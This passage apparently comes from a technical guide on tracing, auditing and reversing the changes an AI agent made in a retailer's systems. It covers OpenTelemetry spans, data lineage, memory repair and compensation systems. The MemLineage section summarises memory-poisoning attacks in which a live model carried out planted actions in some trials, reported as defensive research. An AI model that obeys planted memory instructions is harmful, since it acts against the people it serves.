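A span is a record of one operation. It has a name, a start and end time, an identifier, the identifier of the span that started it, and a set of named values called attributes. A trace is the tree of all spans that share a trace identifier. For the tree to extend across programs, each program has to pass the trace identifier and its current span's identifier to the next one, which is called context propagation. Web requests usually carry both in a header named `traceparent`:

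`00-7c1e5a90b3d24f6881aa02c94de7f315-5b20e1c79a3f4d06-01`

The four parts are the format's version, the trace identifier, the calling span's identifier, and a flag for whether the caller is recording the trace.

Without most of the model calls and the steps that only read data, the trace of the retailer's session looks like this:

```text
invoke_agent pricing-agent                  14:01:05
├─ chat (the model asks to edit a file)     14:01:06
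├─ execute_tool edit_file          c-0012   14:01:20
├─ execute_tool run_shell          c-0019   14:03:10
├─ execute_tool run_sql            c-0024   14:05:11
│  └─ UPDATE products                       14:05:11
├─ execute_tool set_bucket_policy  c-0031   14:07:31
│  └─ PUT catalogue-images                  14:07:31
└─ execute_tool send_email         c-0036   14:08:20
```

The tree shows nothing below the shell call, although the script rewrote two files and deleted a folder. Its only kind of link shows that one operation ran inside another, so the edit to `pricing.yaml` and the script run appear side by side, and nothing shows that the script read the edited file. In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues use the word provenance only for records that distinguish several kinds of relation, so this tree would not qualify.

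### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides tracing libraries and standard names for the data in traces. The three span types in the tree come from its conventions for generative AI. A recent version of *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also defines `create_agent` and `invoke_workflow` spans, and distinguishes agents that run inside the caller's program from those on a remote service. If the retailer used a remote agent service, the retailer's own trace might contain a single span for the whole run and none of the tool calls.

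OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the attributes of a tool call:

| Attribute | Value for the bucket policy | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `execute_tool` | Required |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | `set_bucket_policy` | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | `c-0031` | Recommended if available |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | The bucket's name and the new policy | Opt-in |
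| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Success, request number `7QX2` | Opt-in |
| `error.type` | Absent | Required if the call failed |

An opt-in attribute is recorded only if someone turns it on, and even then the result attribute applies only to successful calls. If a script deleted half of a folder and then failed, the span would contain a general error type such as `timeout`, but not the output that might show how far the script got.

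The list also omits the session identifier. The conventions put it in `gen_ai.conversation.id` on the `invoke_agent` span, and OpenTelemetry lets developers add it to other spans. The retailer's harness should add it to every tool-call span, so that the span can still be matched to its session if its parent is lost.

The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the attribute that identifies the model's provider. Version 1.38 added details of tool calls. Recorders built for version 1.36 or earlier are supposed to keep their old format unless the user sets an environment variable, so some of them probably have no standard place for a tool's arguments. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to a separate repository. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*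 (Wang, 2026), they had the status "Development" and no official release there as of 21 August. A repair program that reads traces should therefore check which version of the conventions they follow.

### Why a trace is an unreliable change record

People mostly use traces to find slow steps and estimate costs, and a few missing spans hardly affect either. But when they use a trace for repair, one missing span can leave a damaged object out of the write set.

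Many systems keep only a sample of their traces to save money. If a platform keeps one trace in ten at random, the retailer has a 10% chance of having this one. Rules that keep slow or failed traces wouldn't help, because all the agent's calls succeeded at normal speed. The retailer should keep every trace from an agent that can make changes. It needs to check the sampling setting in both the harness and any program that forwards traces, since either can drop them.

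Traces also omit content by default, so the trace would show that the agent sent an email, but not the recipients or the text. Turning on content capture helps, but the conventions allow recorders to shorten messages, and long ones may exceed the platform's size limits. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference on the span, which also allows separate access rules for sensitive text.

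A recorder can capture the input and output of each model call through an upload hook, a function that runs even when sampling drops the trace. NewReleases' *opentelemetry-util-genai 0.1b0* lists such a hook for Python that works with several kinds of storage. The hook receives a tool's result only as part of the next model call's input, so if the harness crashes before that call, the result is missing from the record.

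A more serious problem is that a harness usually keeps finished spans in memory and sends them in batches, so a crash or a full queue loses some of them. An operation also normally has to end before its span can leave the harness, so a deletion interrupted by a crash may leave no span, whereas a durable tool-call log would contain its intention entry. The crash also loses the `invoke_agent` span, because that span ends last.

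An empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting (OpenTelemetry, 2026). To detect lost records, the harness can number its tool calls and compare the count in its own log with the count on the platform.

Platforms often delete traces after a few days or weeks. The retailer should copy its agents' traces to its own storage and keep them for as long as it keeps the before-images. Message content may be in a separate event instead of on the span, so the copy has to include those events.

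The harness's tracing library traces only the harness process. To extend the trace into `reprice.py`, the harness can pass the trace context in an environment variable, but the script needs a tracing library that reads it. OpenTelemetry's eBPF tool, which reached version 1.0.0 in October 2026, can observe running Linux programs without changes to their source code. It mainly records requests between programs, so finding changed files still requires a file record or the process matching described earlier.

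The conventions have no attribute for the value that a tool replaced. The harness can add a custom attribute containing the fingerprint of the saved copy. This works better than putting whole files on spans, which have size limits and are kept only briefly.

### What current tools send and display

Coding agents differ in what they export. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* (May 2026) describes three:

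| Agent | What it sends | Consequence for a repair |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code Copilot | Traces, metrics and events; tool arguments only if `captureContent` is on | Good structure, but the default trace can't show what a call changed |
| OpenAI Codex | Log events and metrics for requests, tool calls and sessions | The retailer has to connect the events by their identifiers |
| Claude Code | Metrics and log events, with traces in beta | The log events are the safer source while traces are in beta |

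Honeycomb, a commercial observability platform, tells developers to use standard span names so that its timeline of agent activity can recognise each operation. It also lets them rename attributes that don't follow the conventions, which helps with older recorders but can't supply arguments that the harness never captured. Honeycomb also recommends marking the parent span as failed when a tool call fails. Someone planning a repair should still examine a failed run, because its other calls may have made changes.

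The Aspire Dashboard is a free viewer that OpenTelemetry considers well suited to local development. The sample command in OpenTelemetry's post turns off the login and runs the viewer in a container that Docker deletes when it stops. This setup is convenient for debugging on a laptop, but the retailer would lose its evidence the first time someone restarted the viewer.

### Using the trace as an index

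A more reliable approach is to use the trace only to find changes, and to read the changes themselves from the systems where they happened. This requires the harness to put the session identifier into every system it uses. A session identifier is better than a trace identifier because a long session can produce several traces, such as one for each user message.

| Change | Where the harness puts `s-4127` | What a search finds |
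|---|---|---|
| 40 prices | The marker message in the database transaction | The transaction's number, and through it all 40 row events |
| Bucket policy | The name of the temporary role session | Every logged request made with those credentials |
| `pricing.yaml`, if it is in Git | A line in the commit message, `Agent-Session: s-4127` | The commit, with the old and new text |
| Two emails | A header, `X-Agent-Session: s-4127` | The sent messages and their recipients |

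Ordinary files have no such field, so the script's changes have to come from a file record with process labels.

The harness should also record who assigned the task. TinyFish notes that OpenTelemetry's agent attributes identify the software that ran, but not who authorised it or under what limits. In the retailer's case, whoever assigned the task is also the best person to ask which 12 prices should have changed.

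### Joining two changes to their tool calls

Suppose the agent made all 40 price changes in transaction 8812, and the harness included the call identifier in the marker message. The join for product 17 takes two steps:

| Record | Contents | Connects through |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-call span | Session `s-4127`, call `c-0024` | Call identifier |
| Marker message | "s-4127 c-0024", transaction 8812 | Call identifier and transaction number |
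| Row event | Product 17, 9.95 to 8.96, transaction 8812 | Transaction number |

The row event contains the old price, and the span leads to the model's reason for the change. The join should also include the database server's name, because another server can also have a transaction 8812.

For the bucket policy, the request number connects the two records directly. This query assumes that the retailer has loaded the harness's calls to AWS and the successful changes from CloudTrail into two tables:

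```sql
SELECT t.call_id, c.event_name, c.bucket, c.request_id
FROM (SELECT * FROM aws_tool_calls
      WHERE session = 's-4127') AS t
FULL JOIN
     (SELECT * FROM cloud_changes
      WHERE role_session = 's-4127') AS c
  ON c.request_id = t.request_id;
```

A full join keeps unmatched rows from both sides. The retailer's session produces only the first row below, but a messier session could produce all three:

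| Tool call | Change | Bucket | Request | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `c-0031` | `PutBucketPolicy` | `catalogue-images` | `7QX2` | The call made this change |
| None | `PutBucketPolicy` | `supplier-files` | `7QR5` | A script used the agent's credentials |
| `c-0033` | None | None | None | The call failed, only read data, or its log entry is late |

The row without a tool call is the most valuable because it shows a change that the harness didn't log. The session conditions have to stay inside the two subqueries because applying `t.session = 's-4127'` after the join would remove that row.

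### When the join goes wrong

Clocks on different machines rarely agree. Suppose the harness sends an update at 14:05:11.2 and receives the reply at 14:05:12.0 by its own clock, while the database timestamps the commit 14:05:14.5. The commit must have happened between the request and the reply, so the database's clock is between 2.5 and 3.3 seconds ahead. A repair program can correct for this difference when ordering events from several systems. It should order changes within one database by their position in the log, which doesn't depend on any clock.

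**Retries** can produce two changes from one tool call. AWS's client libraries repeat some failed requests automatically, and each attempt gets its own request number. If the first attempt to set the bucket policy succeeded but its reply was lost, CloudTrail would contain two successful requests, `7QX1` and `7QX2`, while the harness might have logged only the second. Someone looking for the old policy in the request before `7QX2` would find the agent's own policy and restore that instead. Whoever reverses the change has to treat both attempts as one call and look for the request before `7QX1`.

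OpenTelemetry has separate conventions for tool calls made through MCP, so two recorders may each produce a span for the same call. The number of spans is therefore not a reliable count of the changes an agent made.

**Parallel sub-agents** may each have their own conversation identifier. If the pricing agent gives the emails to a sub-agent and the harness labels those emails only with the sub-agent's identifier, a search for `s-4127` misses them. Identifiers such as `s-4127.1` and `s-4127.2` distinguish the sub-agents and show which session they belong to. The search should match either exactly `s-4127` or anything starting with `s-4127.`, including the dot, because a search without the dot would also return session `s-41270`.

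**Some services drop the identifier.** A mail provider may remove unfamiliar headers, and many services have no field for extra information. The harness should also save any identifier the service returns, such as the email's message number or the commit's fingerprint, which the join can use instead. If the service returns nothing useful, the records can only be matched by object, account and time. A repair program shouldn't reverse a change based on those alone, since two runs of the same agent could have changed the same object within a minute of each other.

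## Following agent-written data into other systems

The joined records show which call changed each price, but not which other systems then used the prices. Suppose the retailer finds the mistake the next morning, and by 10:00 it has restored 25 of the 28 wrong prices and a person has settled the other three. But at 02:00 the nightly job had copied the wrong prices into the sales report, and another job had used the report to compute totals for each product category. At 09:15 a buyer downloaded the report and cancelled an order for a product that seemed to earn too little. Correcting the product table does not fix the report or the totals, or reinstate the order.

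Finding these effects requires data lineage, a record of which datasets come from which others and which jobs produced them. Data lineage is a kind of provenance graph, with tables and jobs in place of files and processes.

### Tables, columns, rows and values

*Relational Database Data Lineage Ontology* (2026), a vocabulary that extends PROV, has a separate relation for each of four levels of detail. For the retailer they would record the following:

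- **Table:** the sales report comes from the product table and the order table.
- **Column:** the report's price column comes from the product table's price column.
- **Row:** the report's row for product 17 comes from that product's row and its orders.
- **Value:** the 8.96 in that row comes from the 8.96 in the product table.

Suppose the shop sells 2,000 products and the report has a row for each. The category job turns the report into 40 totals. A third job reads only the units sold and lists 300 products to reorder. The 28 wrongly priced products belong to six categories, and five of the 28 are on the reorder list.

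| Level of lineage | Sales report | Category totals | Reorder list | Rows marked as affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 2,000 | 40 | 300 | 2,340 |
| Column | 2,000 | 40 | 0 | 2,040 |
| Row | 28 | 6 | 5 | 39 |
| Value | 28 | 6 | 0 | 34 |

Table-level lineage marks almost 70 times as many rows as value-level lineage. This is dependency explosion again, with rows in place of files.

The most detailed level can also miss some effects. Customers may have bought more of the 28 products because they were cheap, which would raise the quantities on the reorder list. No lineage record contains that link, because it runs through the customers' decisions. Similarly, if a wrong price pushes a product out of a top-ten list, the list is wrong even though none of its ten rows comes from that price. For jobs that rank or filter rows, the retailer should therefore check column-level links too.

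### Collecting lineage

**Query parsing** derives lineage from the text of SQL queries. *LINEAGEX* (2025) describes a tool that builds a column-level graph this way without running the queries. Its main use is impact analysis, or finding what a change to one table would affect. According to the paper, existing tools often get columns wrong because they lack metadata. For example, `SELECT *` doesn't name any columns, so a parser needs the table's definition. The text of a query also doesn't show which rows it matched or whether anyone ran it, and an SQL parser can't follow data through a Python script.

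In **job instrumentation**, the programs that run jobs report what each run reads and writes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls OpenLineage the dominant open standard for these reports. OpenLineage distinguishes a job (a named process) from a run (one execution of it). When a run starts, completes or fails, it sends an event listing its input and output datasets. Optional blocks called facets add details such as the SQL text or the links between columns. Column-level lineage is on by default in Spark, a system for processing large datasets.

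Listing only a job's inputs and outputs can create false links in the lineage graph. OpenLineage gives the example of a job that reads customers and orders and writes a separate summary of each. If every input counts as a source of every output, the graph has four links, but only two are real. New facets can record the two real links directly. OpenLineage introduced them as an experimental proposal, so many tools probably don't send them yet.

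OpenLineage's *Object Model* explains that the system that stores the lineage gets its information about datasets from the jobs that run. That system would therefore miss an employee's manual edit, and it would also miss the agent's `reprice.py` unless someone had added reporting code to the script.

**Annotations** travel with the data. The retailer could add a column to the product table recording which transaction last changed each price, and have the nightly job copy that column into the report. Anyone could then find the rows with prices from transaction 8812, even in an exported spreadsheet. But every job has to copy the column, and a total over 50 products would need a list of 50 transactions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes access-control systems that pass labels for sensitive data from a source to everything derived from it. The retailer could use the same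 mechanism for a "suspect" label.

Parsing and instrumentation cannot track data once it leaves the systems they cover. If the buyer pastes the report into a spreadsheet and emails it to a colleague, the lineage graph still ends at the report. No method records that a manager read a number and repeated it in a meeting. The retailer can at least use download and access logs to identify everyone who opened the report between 02:00 and its correction, and ask them where the data went.

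### Searching forward from the wrong prices

The search starts from the wrong values and moves forward in time:

1. List each wrong value with the time the agent wrote it and the time someone replaced it.
2. Go through the later job runs in order. If a run read a listed value while it was wrong, add whatever the run computed from it.
3. When a run replaces a listed output using only clean input, stop following that output from then on. Keep the old version on the list, because other jobs or people may already have used it.

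Suppose a feed also sends all prices to a comparison website every hour:

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 13:50 | The feed sends the prices | Ignored, because the agent hadn't changed them yet |
| 14:05 | The agent cuts the prices | 28 values go on the list |
| 14:50 | The feed sends the prices again | 28 prices on the website go on the list |
| 02:00 | The nightly job writes the sales report | 28 rows go on the list |
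| 02:20 | Another job computes the category totals | Six totals go on the list |
| 09:15 | The buyer downloads the report | Her copy goes on the list, thanks to the download log |
| 10:00 | The retailer restores the prices | The search stops following the product table |
| 10:50 | The feed replaces all prices on the website | The search stops following the website |
| 11:00 | A job computes the value of the stock | Ignored, because it read restored prices |

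The three prices that the employee edited before the nightly job need more care. The mug's price of 5.20 is half of a figure based on the agent's 9.90, so it belongs on the list. If she had instead copied the price from a supplier's catalogue, it would count as clean input. The database log shows the new price but not where she got it, so someone has to ask her.

A run's start time is also too imprecise, because a job that started at 14:04 might have read the prices at 14:06. OpenLineage's dataset version facet solves this for databases that number their versions. Otherwise, the search should include every run that was in progress at 14:05.

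### Influenced by a wrong price, or wrong because of it

A wrong input doesn't always lead to a wrong output. Suppose a nightly job builds the shop's "under 10.00" page. It read 8.96 for product 17, but the product would also qualify at its proper price of 9.95. The agent also cut a lamp's price from 10.50 to 9.45, so the lamp is on the page when it shouldn't be. The forward search marks both products, although only the lamp's entry is wrong.

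The retailer can tell the two cases apart by rerunning the job on a copy of the data with the proper prices and comparing the results. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly suggests replaying an agent's run or removing a suspected source to separate correlation from causation. If a language model wrote the output, the comparison requires several runs of each version because the model's output varies.

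*StateGuard* (2026) reports that in long data analyses by agents using DeepSeek-V4-Pro, steps that built on a wrong step had an error rate about 60 percentage points higher than other steps. Difficult tasks may cause errors in both the earlier and the later step, so this figure probably overstates how often errors spread from one step to the next.

### Choosing a repair for each item

**Recomputing** is usually best for data that a job can rebuild, but a rerun, like a command replay, can produce wrong figures for past sales. Suppose the report calculates sales by multiplying the day's units by the current price. Customers bought ten of product 17 at 9.95 before the agent cut the price and six at 8.96 afterward, so they paid 153.26. The report shows 16 × 8.96 = 143.36, and rerunning the job with the restored price gives 16 × 9.95 = 159.20. To get the correct total, the job has to use the prices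 in the orders.

**Correcting** is better when other people already rely on the old version. If the retailer has sent the category totals to its bank, it should send a dated correction that lists the old and new figures.

The retailer can **mark a value as suspect** when it can't work out the right one. For example, it can mark the five affected rows on the reorder list, because nobody knows how many items customers would have bought at the proper prices. A buyer can still use the list but should check those five quantities.

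People who may have acted on a wrong number need a notification listing the product, the wrong and right figures, and the period when the wrong one was visible. The buyer can then decide whether to place her cancelled order again. A general message that "some prices were incorrect" would leave her to find out whether the error affected her decision.

### The agent's own memory

Many agents save notes for later sessions. Suppose the pricing agent wrote, "Cut 40 prices by 10% for the September sale." A week later, someone asks it for a newsletter. The agent finds the note and advertises 40 reduced products, although 28 are back at full price.

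Deleting the note may not be enough, because the agent may have used it to write other notes. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) defines the lineage closure of a set of memory items as those items plus everything derived from them, directly or indirectly. If a daily summary draws on the note and a weekly profile draws on the summary, the closure contains all three. It also contains their embeddings, the lists of numbers a retrieval index uses to find text with similar meaning. Ding and colleagues warn that an old summary can override fresh evidence because it ranks higher in retrieval.

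#### MemLineage

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, describe a system that records the parents of each memory entry, meaning the entries that the model had in front of it when it wrote the new one. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much the parent influenced the new entry. Each entry also has a trust level, and a higher number means less trustworthy. A new entry *c* takes the worst level among the parents *p* whose weight *w* exceeds a threshold τ:

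trust(*c*) = max { trust(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ }

MemLineage then blocks sensitive actions, such as payments, that rely on an untrusted entry.

The simplest method gives every parent a weight of 1. This misses no recorded parent but marks too much, much like table-level lineage. A second language model can instead estimate each parent's influence, which is more selective but can lose the label over a long chain. If the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later weight is 70% of the one before, the fifth is 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, MemLineage ignores that link and, if no other parent counts, treats the fifth entry as trusted. By default, it also treats entries with no recorded parents as trusted. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on such entries, but also blocks legitimate reminders from the user.

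Signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of simulated attack, and MemLineage stopped all three. The attacks and influence weights were fixed in advance, so this result mainly confirms that the rules work as designed. In a small test with a live model, gpt-5.3-codex, the agent carried out the planted action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage.

Ouyang and Hou stress that "prevention is not recovery". In a banking test with an agent set up to be easy to trick, refusing the planted payments stopped all six attacks, but the agent completed only two of the six original tasks. MemLineage also doesn't rewrite contaminated notes, but it does record the list of parents that a forward search needs.

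#### Repairing derived memories

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) first withdraws every item derived from a bad one, so the agent can't use them during the repair. It then recomputes what it can, has a model rewrite summaries from the remaining valid sources, and removes the rest. A repaired item returns to use only if it passes a check and everything it depends on has returned too.

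In tests, six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items available to the agent. MemoRepair left none, but its design guarantees this when the lineage is complete. However, much of the memory stays withdrawn. After a correction, MemoRepair returned 45% of the potentially repairable items to use in one benchmark and 33% in the other. After a deletion, it returned 22% and 5%.

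The method misses many affected items when even a few lineage links are missing. When the team removed 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and with 5% missing, 61.8% did. These figures are close to what we would expect if finding each item required an unbroken chain of about 19 links. In the retailer's case, if one summary were saved without a record of its sources, the trace could miss everything the agent later wrote from it.

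A bad note may also have led to actions. *MemTX* (2026) matches the repair to the type of item affected. It revokes false beliefs, sets summaries and index entries aside for rebuilding, compensates for actions where possible, and logs the remaining actions, such as sending the newsletter, as irreversible.

#### Keeping memories with independent support

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction between influence and error to memory. The method searches forward from a bad note to find what the agent derived from it, then keeps any result that also has a source the search didn't reach. For example, if the agent used both the bad note and a supplier's announcement to conclude that product 17 was on sale, the method keeps that conclusion.

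The check is lenient because one independent source is enough, even if it supports only part of the result. For example, a travel plan with a destination and a budget passes if a sound source supports the destination but not the budget.

In 150 test cases with planted errors, the method produced a correct new answer in 85.3%, compared with 77.3% when a language model chose the repairs. But when the same question was asked again using the repaired memory, 26.6% of the corrected answers came out wrong, compared with 12.1% when the language model chose the repairs. Rerunning nearly every step lowered this to 7.1% but took 24 model calls per case instead of about 6. The test provides little evidence about cleaning up derived notes, since the method kept 141 of the 143 it evaluated and quarantined none.

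The retailer should therefore withdraw the agent's note and everything derived from it before the next session. It can then restore individual notes after checking that sound sources support everything in them. This check matters most for notes the agent might use to change prices or write to suppliers.

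## From record to targeted reversal

Once the retailer knows what the agent changed and where the wrong prices went, it can plan the whole repair:

1. Stop the session and revoke its credentials. Stopping the harness alone isn't enough, because a script may still be running with its own copy of a key. The retailer should also pause jobs that read the damaged data, such as the nightly report.
2. Assemble the write set from the joined records. Copy the records and the before-images to storage that no cleanup job touches.
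3. Classify each change as wanted or unwanted. Then decide whether the retailer can restore the object, recompute it or only compensate for the change.
4. Compare each object's current value with the values recorded before and after the agent's change.
5. Put the repairs in order.
6. Carry them out under a separate account and session identifier, with a log entry before and after each one.
7. Check every object against the plan, including the changes by other people that should have survived.

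Suppose a colleague also edited `pricing.yaml` after the agent did. The plan might then look like this, in the order of the repairs:

| Object | What the comparison shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket policy | Still the agent's version | Put the old policy back |
| `pricing.yaml` | The colleague has edited it | Remove the agent's lines and keep the colleague's |
| 28 wrong prices | 25 still the agent's, 3 edited since | Restore 25 and refer 3 to a person |
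| `retail.csv`, `trade.csv` | Unchanged since the script ran | Restore the old lines, except for the 12 requested price cuts |
| `old-catalogues` | Still missing | Recreate it from stored copies |
| Sales report, category totals | Computed from wrong prices | Recompute or correct them |
| Two emails | Sent | Send a correction |

Classification comes before restoring because a file can contain both wanted and unwanted changes, as the price files do. Restoring a whole price file would also undo the 12 price cuts that the retailer asked for.

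### Comparing three values

For each unwanted change, let *b* be the before-image, *a* the after-image and *c* the current value:

| Current value | Likely meaning | Action |
|---|---|---|
| *c* = *a* | Nobody has changed the object since | Restore *b* |
| *c* = *b* | Someone has already undone the change | Do nothing |
| *c* is anything else | Someone has changed the object since | Merge the changes or ask a person |

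For 25 of the wrong prices, *c* equals *a*, so the repair restores *b*. The three prices that the employee edited match neither *a* nor *b*, so they go to a person. For the mug, *b* is 11.00, *a* is 9.90 and *c* is 5.20. Without the agent's cut, the employee's two changes would have produced a price of 5.75. To choose between 5.20 and 5.75, the person needs to see all three values and both of the employee's changes.

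A value can also be "absent". For example, if the agent created a file, *b* is "absent", and restoring *b* means deleting the file. If the agent changed an object several times and nobody else changed it in between, the repair can use *b* from the first change and *a* from the last.

The comparison and the write have to happen as one step, or someone could edit the object between them. In a database, an update statement can do both by including the comparison as a condition. Ordinary files usually have no equivalent, so the program needs a lock that every other writer respects. Without one, it can check the file again just before replacing it, but it could still overwrite an edit made in the short time between.

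The rule also makes it safe to restart an interrupted repair. Objects the program has already restored have *c* equal to *b*, so it skips them. Repairs that add or subtract an amount still need their own log.

#### A value that changes and changes back

The rule compares only values, so it can fail when a value changes and later returns to what the agent set, which programmers call the ABA problem. Suppose the agent cut another product's price from 9.50 to 8.55. The employee raised it to 9.20, then deliberately set it back to 8.55 after learning that the supplier had lowered its price. Now *c* equals *a*, so the repair restores 9.50 and overwrites her decision.

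To avoid it, the repair should check the object's history as well as its value. If the database's change stream shows a later change to that price, a person should decide, even if the price now matches the one the agent set. For the bucket policy, the retailer can look for later policy requests in the provider's audit log.

The check should cover only the column the agent changed. Every sale updates a product's stock count, so a check for any change to the row would flag nearly every popular product for human review.

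### Putting repairs in order

The repair has to undo later changes before the earlier ones they build on, as with repeated price cuts and linked database rows. Undoing changes in strict reverse time order works within one database, but clocks may be out of sync across several systems. Following that order can also delay urgent repairs.

The retailer has to reverse changes in a particular order only when one depends on another. The bucket policy doesn't depend on any price, so the retailer should fix it first, before more strangers download the files. It should also correct `pricing.yaml` before anyone runs `reprice.py` again.

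Recomputation goes in the opposite direction. The sales report can be recomputed only after the prices are restored, and the category totals only after the report. The correction to the suppliers comes last because it should contain the final prices.

### When later transactions must run again

Restoring the old values is enough if no later transaction used the agent's values to compute other stored data. If one did, its result may still be wrong after the repair, and someone has to rerun the transaction or correct the result by hand.

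*Ultraverse* (Ko, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that removes one past query from a database's history and replays only the later queries that it could have affected. A later query counts as dependent if it reads or writes a column that the removed query wrote, or if it depends on another dependent query. The system then leaves out of the replay any query that involves only unrelated rows.

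In the paper's example, an attacker transfers $100 from Alice's bank account to Bob's. Later, Charlie opens an account and the bank produces Alice's monthly statement. An analysis of columns alone would mark both later queries as dependent on the transfer. But Charlie has had no dealings with Alice or Bob, so Ultraverse replays only the query for Alice's statement.

Ultraverse runs the replay on a temporary copy while the live database stays in use. It can stop early if every changed table matches its state at the same point in the original history, because the remaining queries would produce the same results as before. It then briefly locks the live database and copies the corrected data into it.

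Replaying the database's queries can still give a wrong result if the application does some of the arithmetic. Suppose an account holds 500. An attacker takes 100, and the owner later sends 50 to a friend. The bank's program reads the balance of 400, subtracts 50 and sends the database a query that sets the balance to 350. If a replay leaves out the attack but repeats that query, the balance is 350 instead of 450.

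Ultraverse avoids this by having developers write the code that handles each user request as a database procedure, so the subtraction is part of the replay. An existing shop would have to rewrite much of its application to use Ultraverse. The method also assumes all the data to be repaired is in one database.

Ko and colleagues compared Ultraverse with restoring a backup in MariaDB and replaying every later transaction that changed data. On five standard benchmarks, Ultraverse cut the number of replayed queries by 90% to 99%. With a billion transactions, recovery took 8.5 hours instead of 84.6 on a benchmark of a wholesaler's orders, and 0.4 hours instead of 95.8 on a benchmark of phone subscribers. Recording the dependencies slowed normal operation by 0.6% to 9.5%.

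The speedup depended on how many independent groups the data contained. The wholesaler, with ten warehouses, recovered about ten times as fast, while the data on 200,000 phone subscribers could be recovered more than 200 times as fast. The retailer's speedup would probably be closer to the wholesaler's, because one customer order can connect many products.

Human decisions are harder to replay. By default, Ultraverse reuses what people originally entered. If Alice has only $50 in the corrected history, her later transfer of $100 fails, although she might have chosen to send less. Engineers can enter different amounts, but they would be guessing. The retailer should therefore replay internal calculations, such as the value of its stock, and leave customers' orders as they were.

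### Undo actions written by a model

In a saga, a developer pairs each step with a compensating action in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it runs, so these pairings have to come from another source.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *GoEx*, an early system for running model-generated actions, and let the model write the undo actions as well. They argued that people often find it easier to judge an action's result than to check the code beforehand, provided they can undo the action. If GoEx has no stored undo action for a request to a web service, it prompts the model to write one and records whether it worked. The idea is to let the model be "wrong at most once", but that one mistake could delete customer records.

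For databases, GoEx can leave the transaction open until the user accepts the result, which makes a rollback reliable but can keep other users waiting. Alternatively, it can commit immediately and rely on a reverse command written by the model. GoEx tests that command on a miniature database, which the model also creates.

Such a test can mislead. If the miniature database contains only prices of 10.00 and 20.00, dividing by 0.9 to undo the price cut passes the test, but because of rounding it doesn't restore a price of 9.95. Patil and colleagues don't report how often the model's undo actions worked.

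### Finding the inverse call in the log

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, leave less of the recovery to the model. Their system logs the inputs and result of every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the error looks temporary, then asks the model for an alternative. If neither works, it rolls back the earlier calls:

1. It rebuilds the graph of completed calls from the log and sorts it so that dependent calls come first.
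2. For each call, it looks up the inverse tool. For `book_flight`, this is `cancel_flight`.
3. It takes the inputs for the inverse tool from the logged call. To cancel the flight, it needs the confirmation reference in the airline's reply.
4. It runs the inverse tool and marks the original call as compensated.

A developer can list each tool with its inverse, or a tool's author can name the inverse in its MCP description. If nobody has done so, a model chooses the inverse tool and its inputs. Most of the tests relied on the model's guesses, so they don't show how well RAC works without them.

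The confirmation reference is the kind of handle that Ding and colleagues consider necessary for rollback. If the log doesn't keep it, RAC may be able to determine that it should cancel a flight but not which one. The survey found 27 works with any form of rollback, out of 435, compared with 269 on retrieving stored information. The gap remained after fifteen extra rounds of searching for work on rollback and related topics. Tests of agents rarely give developers a reason to work on rollback. The survey notes that AppWorld and τ-bench, two benchmarks in which agents change data, check whether an action was correct but not whether the agent could have undone it.

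The inputs and results in RAC's log are enough to cancel a booking, but reversing `set_bucket_policy` also requires a copy of the old policy, which the log doesn't save.

#### How well it worked

Perera and colleagues added three tests with failures that the task description didn't mention. They ran each test three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and repeated them with GPT-5.4. They compared RAC with a plain agent, an agent with written recovery instructions, and SagaLLM, which plans the steps and their compensations in advance. The table gives the number of successful runs out of three:

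| Test | Plain agent | With instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Machines fail permanently | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Third flight booking fails, so the agent must cancel the first two | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| The same booking test with GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The booking test is the most relevant to repair because it requires undoing steps that succeeded. Every method failed it with the stronger model, and three runs are too few to explain why. The comparison with SagaLLM is also uncertain because the team couldn't get its published code to work and had to modify it.

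On a larger benchmark of customer-service tasks, RAC succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the industry, and the plain agent in 45% to 90%. The benchmark also counts a case as successful if the agent rightly hands it to a person. RAC didn't always use fewer tokens. In the telecom tasks it used 176,000, compared with SagaLLM's 100,000, probably because it completed nearly all the tasks while SagaLLM handed most of them to a person.

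RAC rolls back everything the agent did, so it isn't a tool for targeted reversal. In the retailer's case, it would also undo the 12 correct price cuts.

#### When the compensation fails

If RAC can't find an inverse tool, it treats the original call as having no side effects. That is sensible for a call that prints text on a screen, but it could make RAC skip the supplier emails without warning. A repair program should instead list every call without an inverse unless someone has marked the tool as harmless.

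Even the right inverse tool can fail. An airline may refuse a cancellation after a deadline. A refund request may time out after the bank has accepted it, so a careless retry pays the customer twice. The model may also pass the wrong booking reference and cancel someone else's trip. A compensation therefore needs the same safeguards as any other risky call, including an intention entry and an idempotency key.

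When a compensation fails, RAC's published algorithm stops the rollback and reports an error to the user. It would be better for the retailer if the rollback continued with repairs that don't depend on the failed one, such as making the bucket private even if the correction to one supplier bounces.

Too much compensation can also do damage. When SagaLLM ran the permanent-failure test without limits, it replanned ten times and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. The compensations were simulated, but real cancellations can cost money.

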